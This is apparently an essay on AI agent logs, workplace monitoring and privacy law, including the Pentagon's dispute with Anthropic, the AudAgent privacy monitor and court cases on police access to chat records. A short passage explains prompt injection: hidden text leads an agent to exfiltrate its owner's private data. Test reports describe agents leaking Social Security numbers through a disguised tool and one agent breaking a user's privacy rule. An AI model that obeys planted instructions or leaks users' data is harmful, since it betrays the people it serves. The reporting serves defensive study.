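The contract dispute that led the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk was partly about this kind of search. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI. The American government can buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, but a powerful model could automatically combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life, on a massive scale. Amodei supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so his exception for mass surveillance would not have protected people abroad.

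Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, denied the same day that his department wanted AI for the mass surveillance of Americans, and said that such surveillance would be illegal. He repeated that it wanted Claude for "all lawful purposes". AP noted that he didn't explain what that phrase covered.

Parnell, unlike Amodei, may not have counted the analysis of purchased records as mass surveillance, in which case the Pentagon could keep its word and still do what Amodei feared. If he did count it, the exception would have barely restricted the Pentagon. Amodei did not accuse the Pentagon of using Claude for such analysis, and wrote that, as far as Anthropic knew, the exceptions had not slowed the military's use of its models.

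The Pentagon's better argument was that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task at a critical moment. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), their evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency.

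Fortune (2026) reported that Trump ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic after the talks failed. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August and found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

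Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law defines the risk as sabotage by an "adversary", while the second covers "any person" who might manipulate a system. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority in Washington had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter under the second law. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under that law too.

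In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision could expose American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

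A company's refusal may not protect people for long, because a government that loses one model can buy another or download one. AP reported in February that Anthropic was the last of its peers not to supply its technology to a new internal military network. David Bader, a computer scientist quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), said that building profiles of millions of Americans used to be computationally impractical and that AI had made it trivial.

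### New uses for old logs

Companies can find new uses for logs they already hold, without a break-in or an official demand. For example, an employer can use token counts kept for billing to rank its staff. Mistral lists model training as "opt-out" on several of its plans, which suggests that it may train on a customer's data unless the customer objects, even if the customer has never looked at that setting.

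Companies could also use agents' logs to target advertising. Schneier recalls that Google once planned to choose advertisements based on what people wrote in Gmail, but later stopped. He believes it stopped because advertisers learned too little from keywords in emails, though this is a guess about Google's motives. They would learn more from an agent's log, because someone who asks an agent to compare divorce lawyers and find a two-bedroom flat has described their plans in plain sentences.

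Some reuse of monitoring records is helpful. Gong and colleagues needed records of employees' queries for their research, and the results could persuade other employers to drop a wasteful target. They published totals, so a reader can't tell which employees sent the pointless queries, but a manager with access to the original records might be able to.

### What a thief would find

Monitoring logs hold in one place passwords, confidential messages and details of working habits that would otherwise be spread over many systems. A thief who copied the logs could have a model search them as cheaply as the employer can.

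There seems to be no well-documented public case of anyone stealing a large store of agent logs. A leak at Meta is perhaps the nearest. People Matters' *Meta launches AI leaderboard to track employees* describes "Claudeonomics", which ranked the company's 250 heaviest AI users. Meta shut the leaderboard down within days because data from it had spread outside the company.

Token totals reveal little about a person, so the damage was probably small. The leak would have been much worse if the leaderboard had included people's prompts. The leak also suggests that insiders are a danger too, since anyone allowed to see a dashboard can copy its contents.

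### Agents in the operating system

Some critics think the greatest danger is an agent that can see everything on a person's phone or computer. Signal, an encrypted messaging service, depends on the operating systems of its users' devices. Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, and her colleague Udbhav Tiwari criticised such agents at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference, in December 2025. LeVasseur (2026) summarises their talk in *AI Agent, AI Spy*.

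Whittaker and Tiwari argue that an agent with one narrow job needs little information, but a "robot butler" that handles all kinds of tasks needs to know almost everything about its owner. Companies are therefore building agents into operating systems and even hardware, where the agents could observe every program and everyone who uses the device. Encryption protects a Signal message between two phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it, and an agent in the operating system could read it at that point.

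An agent with this much access is also worth attacking. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page. If the agent follows them, it may send out its owner's private information. Whittaker and Tiwari add that the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools and data, "standardizes the exfiltration path for attackers".

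They also argue that agents are too unreliable for such access. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has about a 21% chance (0.95³⁰) of completing a 30-step task without an error.

This last argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. An agent can often notice a failed step and try again. Most failures, such as booking the wrong restaurant, also have nothing to do with privacy. To complete 90% of 30-step tasks without a mistake, an agent would need to get each step right about 99.6% of the time, and future models may do so. The argument about access doesn't depend on errors, and it may become stronger as agents improve, because people will trust a reliable agent with more of their lives.

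LeVasseur admires the talk and doesn't include a response from the companies that make operating systems. They could reply that the operating system already handles every message on the device, and that an agent whose model runs on the device need not send the data anywhere. That would be a good answer to the fear that the company will read people's messages. It is less convincing if the agent keeps a searchable record, because a violent partner or a police officer who unlocks the phone could then search months of someone's activity in a minute.

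Whittaker and Tiwari recommend that companies stop deploying agents recklessly, give agents access only when users have opted in, and explain clearly what the agents do. LeVasseur calls these measures valuable but doubts that transparency will help much, because users would receive a huge amount of information about software that behaves unpredictably.

### A monitor for the user

A program can go through that information on the user's behalf. Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AudAgent*, present a tool that watches an agent as it works and checks whether it follows its provider's privacy policy. It works in four steps:

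1. Several language models read the policy and list the types of data it covers. For each type they note how the agent may collect the data, for what purpose, who may receive it and how long the provider may keep it.
2. While the agent runs, a Microsoft program called Presidio looks for personal data in the text that passes between the user, the agent and its tools. Presidio runs on the user's own computer.
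3. AudAgent labels each piece of data it finds with its source, its recipient, whether the task used it and how long the agent has had it.
4. It compares the labels with the policy, then shows any violation in the user's web browser or blocks the action.

The first step relies on voting. Suppose M models each judge correctly with probability α whether an item belongs in the list, and m of them vote to include it. The probability that the item really belongs is then

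P = 1 / (1 + ((1 − α) / α)^(2m − M))

If four models are each right 80% of the time, an item with three votes has a 94% chance of being correct. Zheng and colleagues admit that this figure is idealised, because it assumes the models make independent mistakes.

One demonstration suggests that an agent can follow its provider's policy and still do something its user has forbidden. A user gave an agent running on Claude some details about a friend called Bob and asked it to find more. Anthropic's policy allowed the agent to process Bob's details, but the user had added a rule against sending personal email addresses to outside tools. AudAgent detected that the agent was about to send Bob's email address to a search service.

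### Social Security numbers

Zheng and colleagues then tested how four agents without AudAgent's protection handled American Social Security numbers. The user asked each agent to search the web for the user's own number, to see whether it had leaked, and to save the number to a file. In one version, the researchers disguised the web search tool as a file-saving tool.

All four agents refused to put the number into an openly labelled web search. Only the GPT-4o agent also refused to enter it in any other tool, including the disguised one. DeepSeek's agent warned the user about the disguised tool and asked for confirmation, while the Claude and Gemini agents went ahead. None of the four companies' privacy policies explicitly protected these numbers. AudAgent has a built-in rule against collecting or disclosing them, and Zheng and colleagues report that it blocks every attempt by the four agents.

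The test covers one kind of data and one trick, and newer models may behave differently. Refusal is not always better, because a user may have a good reason to ask an agent to save a number in a file. A rule that bans all use of Social Security numbers would presumably also stop an agent from filling in a tax form.

A Social Security number has a fixed format, which makes it easier to recognise than most private information. On 100 prompts from one collection, AudAgent found 75% of the personal details, and 86% of the items it flagged were correct. On 100 samples from a harder collection, it found 52%, and 64% of its flags were correct. If a company used a tool this accurate to remove personal details from logs automatically, it would leave between a quarter and a half of them in place on similar text.

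AudAgent slows agents only slightly. In the three agents whose delay Zheng and colleagues could measure, it added 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to tasks that took two to four seconds, plus just under four seconds when it first started.

AudAgent can check what an agent sends, but not what the recipient does afterwards. It estimates retention from how long data keeps reappearing in the agent's own activity, so it can't tell whether a provider has deleted a prompt after 30 days. Its checks also depend on how specific the privacy policy is, and Zheng says in RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents* that policies are often "too high level". If a policy lets a company share "personal information" with its "service providers", an agent can disclose almost anything and still comply.

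Users can reduce this problem by writing their own rules, including filters for particular words. Priya could tell AudAgent to stop her agent from mentioning her health in an email. Her employer could also install AudAgent on her work laptop and have it flag the word "union". Employers usually decide what software runs on the computers they own, so her employer would not need her permission to do this, though she might need permission to use AudAgent at work.

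## What does the law require, allow and forbid for AI logs?

A European employer that logs what its staff's AI agents do must follow rules about what it keeps, why and for how long. US federal law gives private companies much more freedom to read the records on their own systems, and the main disputes there are about when the police may obtain them.

### What the AI Act makes companies record

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk AI systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery. Others are high-risk because of their intended use in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include education, employment and the justice system.

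*Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must help people recognise when the system becomes a risk or changes substantially, and monitor how it works. The article lists what the log should contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who checked the result.

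Under *Article 19*, providers must keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, have the same minimum, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Each must keep only the logs it controls. If a hospital runs a system on its own servers and the provider never receives the logs, the hospital must keep them. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

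None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

### Are agents covered?

Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, concludes that the Act "does not mandate agentic action logging". This can be consistent with Article 12, which requires logging only for high-risk systems, because Annex III has no category for agents. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents*.

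Priya's coding agent is almost certainly not high-risk, so the Act wouldn't require her employer to log the agent's actions. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk because Annex III covers recruitment, and its provider would have to build in logging.

Chu's criticism still partly applies to the recruitment agent. Article 12 doesn't expressly require an entry for every tool call, or links that let an investigator trace a harmful step back to a request. Agent software may not keep good enough records anyway. Chu cites tests in which every framework examined lost at least 30% of the evidence needed to reconstruct what caused an agent's actions.

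General-purpose agents are harder to classify because their users decide what to do with them. If an employer uses an ordinary office agent to rank job applicants, Article 25 may make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's duty to keep logs.

Annex III also covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If Priya's employer used a model to read her agent's logs and rate her performance, that model would be high-risk, even though the agent isn't. The Act would then require a record of the monitoring but not of the agent. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned most AI that infers workers' emotions.

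### What European privacy law forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to logs that contain personal information, whether or not the system is high-risk. A company needs a legal basis and a specific purpose for keeping the information. It must collect only what that purpose requires and delete the information when it is no longer needed. These rules also protect Tom, even though he never used the agent.

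An employer that kept logs to catch intruders and later searched them for questions about unions would almost certainly break the law. The second purpose has little to do with the first, and the GDPR gives extra protection to information about union membership and health. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

It is harder to decide how much of an agent's log is necessary, because nobody knows in advance which detail will explain a failure. A company could keep the times, tool names and links for six months but delete the text sooner, unless an investigation needs it. The AI Act seems to allow this, since data protection law can override its six-month minimum. But a log without the applicants' CVs may not show why a recruitment agent rejected someone.

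Employers usually can't rely on employees' consent to monitoring, because few people feel free to refuse their boss. An employer normally has to show a legitimate reason for monitoring that outweighs the harm to employees' privacy. Intrusive monitoring may also require a written impact assessment. If it involves a high-risk AI system, Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to use information from the system's provider in that assessment. National laws can add requirements. In Germany, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance.

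The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, set limits on reading employees' messages in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017). A company had recorded an engineer's instant messages, including private ones to his brother and fiancée, and dismissed him for personal use of the account. The court found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy. The Romanian courts should have asked whether he knew beforehand that his employer might read the content of his messages, whether the company had a good reason to read it and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A court could ask the same questions about an employer that reads its staff's AI prompts.

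### What American companies may read

The Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA) of 1986 restricts companies' access to their users' communications, but it has broad exceptions. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025) lists the main ones as user consent, the ordinary course of business, and protection of the provider's rights and property. An AI company could probably use the last exception to look for users who are distilling its models. Companies usually try to get consent through their privacy policies, although lawyers often question whether that is enough.

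Another exception allows, but does not require, a provider to tell the police if it reasonably believes that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious physical injury.

Employers can use some of the same exceptions. If Priya's company owns the system and has told her that it records what her agent does, she would find it hard to object under the ECPA. Other laws still limit what the company can do with the records. For instance, federal labour law bars most private employers from spying on union organising.

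The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people only from unreasonable searches by the government. It doesn't stop an AI company from reading its customers' prompts, or a private employer from reading its staff's. It matters when the government obtains the records, or has a company search them on its behalf.

### Reporting without searching

US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online services to report any child sexual abuse material they find to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, but it does not require them to look for it.

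The law has survived constitutional challenges because it requires companies to report what they find but doesn't require them to search. If Congress ordered companies to search everyone's messages, a court might treat the companies as government agents and their searches as unlawful without a warrant. In *United States v. Rosenow*, a federal appeals court held that "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching", because the companies were free not to search.

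Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to the government may test that distinction, because the Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back its export controls if the company broke its commitments. A defendant whose prompts were reported under that promise could argue that Anthropic had searched them on the government's behalf. The argument might well fail, since Anthropic was already monitoring users for its own reasons, but it is stronger than it would be under a law that expressly lets companies choose not to search.

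De Mello Barreto sees a good case for reporting AI misuse to a central body. A user banned by one provider can move to another, which has no way of knowing about the ban. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report AI safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of discovering them.

However, a company that has to report whatever it finds may decide to monitor less. It could move its models onto users' own devices, or encrypt conversations so that it can't read them. WhatsApp's encryption already prevents Meta from finding abuse material there, although Meta reports what it finds on public Facebook feeds.

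In July 2025 Google moved its users' location histories from its own servers to their devices, and it told the Supreme Court that it can no longer answer police requests for data on everyone near a crime scene. The change protected the privacy of hundreds of millions of people but removed a source of evidence. An AI company could also move agents' logs to users' devices, but it would lose the records it needs to detect misuse and fix faults.

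### Could AI records work like bank records?

Because of this weakness, de Mello Barreto considers a duty to keep certain records, modelled on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. That law required banks to record customers' identities and transactions, and to report transactions above set amounts.

The Supreme Court upheld the law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The law covered specific kinds of transaction, the records had a clear connection to law enforcement, and the government still needed legal process to obtain them. A similar law for AI could require providers to record certain high-risk requests, require police to get a court's permission to see them, and cover only threats such as biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure.

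Two more Supreme Court cases support treating AI records like bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Court held that a customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his cheques and deposit slips, because he had voluntarily given the information to his bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning, now known as the third-party doctrine, to the phone numbers a person dials.

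Later cases, however, gave some data held by companies more protection. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court gave emails held by a provider more protection than ordinary business records. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police carried out a search when they obtained a week of records showing which phone masts a suspect's phone had connected to. De Mello Barreto concludes that if courts treat AI conversations the same way, a duty to keep records might be upheld, but blanket monitoring would be constitutionally suspect.

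The comparison with banking is also weak in practice, because a bank can identify a cash deposit over $10,000 with simple arithmetic, while an AI provider has to judge what a request means. As the earlier example of 10 million accounts showed, even a very accurate classifier can flag far more honest users than malicious ones. Banks must also report activity that looks suspicious, and American financial institutions now file millions of these reports a year.

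A law that required logs of only dangerous requests would miss attacks that people split into harmless-looking parts. Extending it to every request would help detect more of these attacks, but it would also end zero data retention and create an archive that thieves would want to steal.

### The Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie*

De Mello Barreto wrote before the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), which limited the third-party doctrine further. After a man robbed a credit union in Virginia in 2019, the police got a geofence warrant, which required Google to hand over data about every phone within 150 metres around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them data without names. The police narrowed the list in two steps, and Google identified three people, including Okello Chatrie.

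The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres. The government argued that the police had not carried out a search, partly because they had obtained only two hours of Chatrie's movements. It also argued that he had voluntarily shared the data with Google by choosing to turn the service on.

On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against the government by six votes to three. It refused to allow a period of free access, because the police could pick the most revealing two hours from a complete record. It also rejected the argument about choice, because almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to turn something on, and they don't give up their privacy by using a phone in the ordinary way.

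Five justices agreed on the ruling's reasoning, while the sixth, Neil Gorsuch, agreed only with the result. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid, and it did not question searches without a warrant in a real emergency. Because the case concerned data that the police had demanded, it did not settle whether the government may buy similar data, the practice that Amodei objected to in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

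### Would the same protection cover agents' logs?

As of May 2026, no federal court seemed to have ruled on whether people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). Under *Carpenter v. United States*, a court might consider how revealing the records are, how much they cover, and whether people can avoid creating them.

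Agents' logs can be at least as revealing as location data. For example, location data might show that Priya went to a hospital, and she might have explained why in her prompts.

How much the logs cover depends on the user. Priya's agent made seven entries with exact times in 55 seconds, while Location History would have made at most one in that time. But people carry their phones nearly everywhere, and an agent that only fixes software records only part of someone's working life. An agent built into a phone's operating system could record much more.

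De Mello Barreto thought the third consideration supported protection least, because people type their questions deliberately. That argument is harder to make after *Chatrie*, where the Court gave little weight to Chatrie's having turned the service on. The argument is weaker still for agents, because a user types one request and the software records every step that follows.

The Court also compared location histories to emails and documents that people keep on Google's servers and reasonably regard as their own. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, calls this the surest signal so far but warns that it isn't yet law, because the case wasn't about emails or documents. In a discussion summarised by the law firm Perkins Coie, other lawyers had already argued that *Carpenter* protects conversations with chatbots. The digital rights group EFF also says the police need a warrant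 for chat logs.

Some courts have been much less protective. In 2025, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google search records, as William Fallon of the law firm Robinson+Cole reports. A search query is a lot like a short prompt. *Chatrie* weakens the reasoning in *Kurtz* but did not involve search records, so lower courts could still disagree.

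Employees' logs are probably less protected from the police than personal ones. If the police ask Priya's employer for its own logs, the company can probably hand them over voluntarily, and Priya may have no say.

Users can't count on legal privilege to protect their AI logs. A federal judge in Manhattan ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude, according to the legal directory Best Lawyers.

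### Finding a person from a prompt

The Stored Communications Act, which is part of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), gives users some protection whatever the courts decide about the Constitution. Depending on the kind of data, the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant to obtain it. The Congressional Research Service thinks investigators may already be getting warrants for some chatbot records.

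In September 2025, federal investigators in a child exploitation case used a warrant to identify a ChatGPT user from his prompts. They knew the suspect only by an online username, but he had told an undercover investigator that he once asked ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. The warrant ordered OpenAI to identify the person who had sent that prompt on about 18 April, and to hand over the account's login details and other identifying information for that month.

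The prompt was so unusual that it probably matched only one person, but a warrant to identify everyone who had asked how to avoid cameras at a protest would expose many innocent people. Courts disagree about warrants that police use to find an unknown suspect from a clue. In 2024, one federal appeals court held that a geofence warrant was an unlawful general warrant, which lets officials search people's property without a specific target.

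The use of these searches can grow quickly. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. With a language model, investigators could also search by meaning without knowing a suspect's exact words.

### The order to keep deleted chats

A court can also force a provider to keep logs it has promised to delete. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and wanted evidence of how people used ChatGPT to access its articles. In May 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs, including logs of conversations users had deleted.

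The order covered free and ordinary paid accounts, and business customers who used OpenAI's programming interface without zero data retention. OpenAI argued that complying would break its privacy promises, but a district judge upheld the order. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the newspaper and other plaintiffs 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

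The plaintiffs had a legitimate need for evidence, and a company facing a lawsuit shouldn't be allowed to destroy it. But most of the people whose chats OpenAI kept had nothing to do with the case. Customers with zero data retention were better protected because OpenAI had not stored their conversations. A promise to delete data after 30 days protects customers less, since a court can block the deletion before the 30 days are up.

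*The Surveillance State*, a commentary by the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman, warns that the police could later ask for an archive that exists only because of a court order. The firm wants a specific warrant for any government access, a log of who looks at the data, and automatic deletion after the lawsuit. It also argues that the third-party doctrine should not apply to an archive the government created. *Chatrie* makes courts more likely to accept that argument, but no court has to yet.

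### When should a provider warn the police?

In February 2026, a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its systems flagged the account for violent content. The company had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm.

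The law allowed OpenAI to make that choice. Like the ECPA, Canada's main privacy law for businesses lets a company disclose information in an emergency but doesn't require it to. After the shooting, OpenAI made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method and a date in the same conversation.

The case for a legal duty to report is that a company shouldn't decide alone whether a threat is serious enough, and that the police can check for other warning signs, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. The police might have prevented the shooting if OpenAI had contacted them, though nobody can know.

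The first argument against a broad duty to report is that it would cause many false alarms. Many people write violent stories or describe angry thoughts they will never act on, and a visit from the police can be frightening or even dangerous. If the law required a report whenever software flagged an account, the police in the earlier example would receive about 100 reports on honest users for every report on a malicious one. With a good second check, they would receive nearly equal numbers of each. A duty to report only after a trained person has reviewed the conversation would therefore be much easier to justify.

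A reporting duty might also deter people from asking for help. Someone with violent thoughts may be safer talking about them than hiding them, and nobody has reliable figures on how many users would stop talking. California's highest court faced a similar problem in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), and held that a therapist may have to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. But a therapist usually knows the patient, while an AI provider may have only a few conversations to judge from and can't easily tell a real plan from fiction.

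Outsiders can't judge from one terrible case whether OpenAI's old threshold was too high. They would need to know how many similar accounts OpenAI had banned and how many of those users went on to hurt someone.

### Would the proposed safeguards work?

De Mello Barreto suggests several limits on any AI monitoring law, including that software flag only specific signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon or hack critical infrastructure. Most users wouldn't be flagged under this limit, but the Tumbler Ridge attacker probably wouldn't have been either. After further tragedies, lawmakers would face pressure to add shootings and then other crimes, and each addition would expose more people's conversations.

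A ban on secondary uses would be the best protection against this, but also the hardest to maintain. Under de Mello Barreto's version, the police could use data from the system only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they came across evidence of another crime. That would remove most of the temptation to search for minor offenders. But officers who found evidence of a murder might be unable to use it, and few politicians would want to defend that.

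He would also prohibit providers from sending the government any conversation that the software had not flagged. This ban is easier to enforce because an auditor can count what leaves the company. It would prevent officials from building their own archive and searching it later for new purposes.

A fixed deletion date would limit what thieves and officials could find, but the *New York Times* case shows that it needs the force of law. De Mello Barreto would let only a warrant postpone deletion. If Congress enacted that rule and applied it to civil lawsuits, a court could no longer order a company to keep everyone's deleted chats for a copyright case, but some plaintiffs would lose evidence.

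Independent boards would review how the monitoring works and whether it is being used for new purposes. To do this properly, they would need to see the flagging rules, the error rates and the log of who had read what. A board that relied on the provider's summary would be unlikely to notice abuse.

Finally, people could sue if someone improperly read or shared their data. The threat of damages would give companies a reason to be careful. But Priya can't sue over a search she never hears about, so the law would have to require notice, perhaps delayed during an investigation.

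The EU has combined several of these safeguards in its rules for police who use AI to identify people in recorded footage. Under Article 26, officers will generally need approval, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose binding decisions a court can review. If approval is refused, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. Every search must be connected to a particular crime, threat or missing person, and police must report their use of the system every year. Like the Act's logging duties, these rules don't apply until December 2027.
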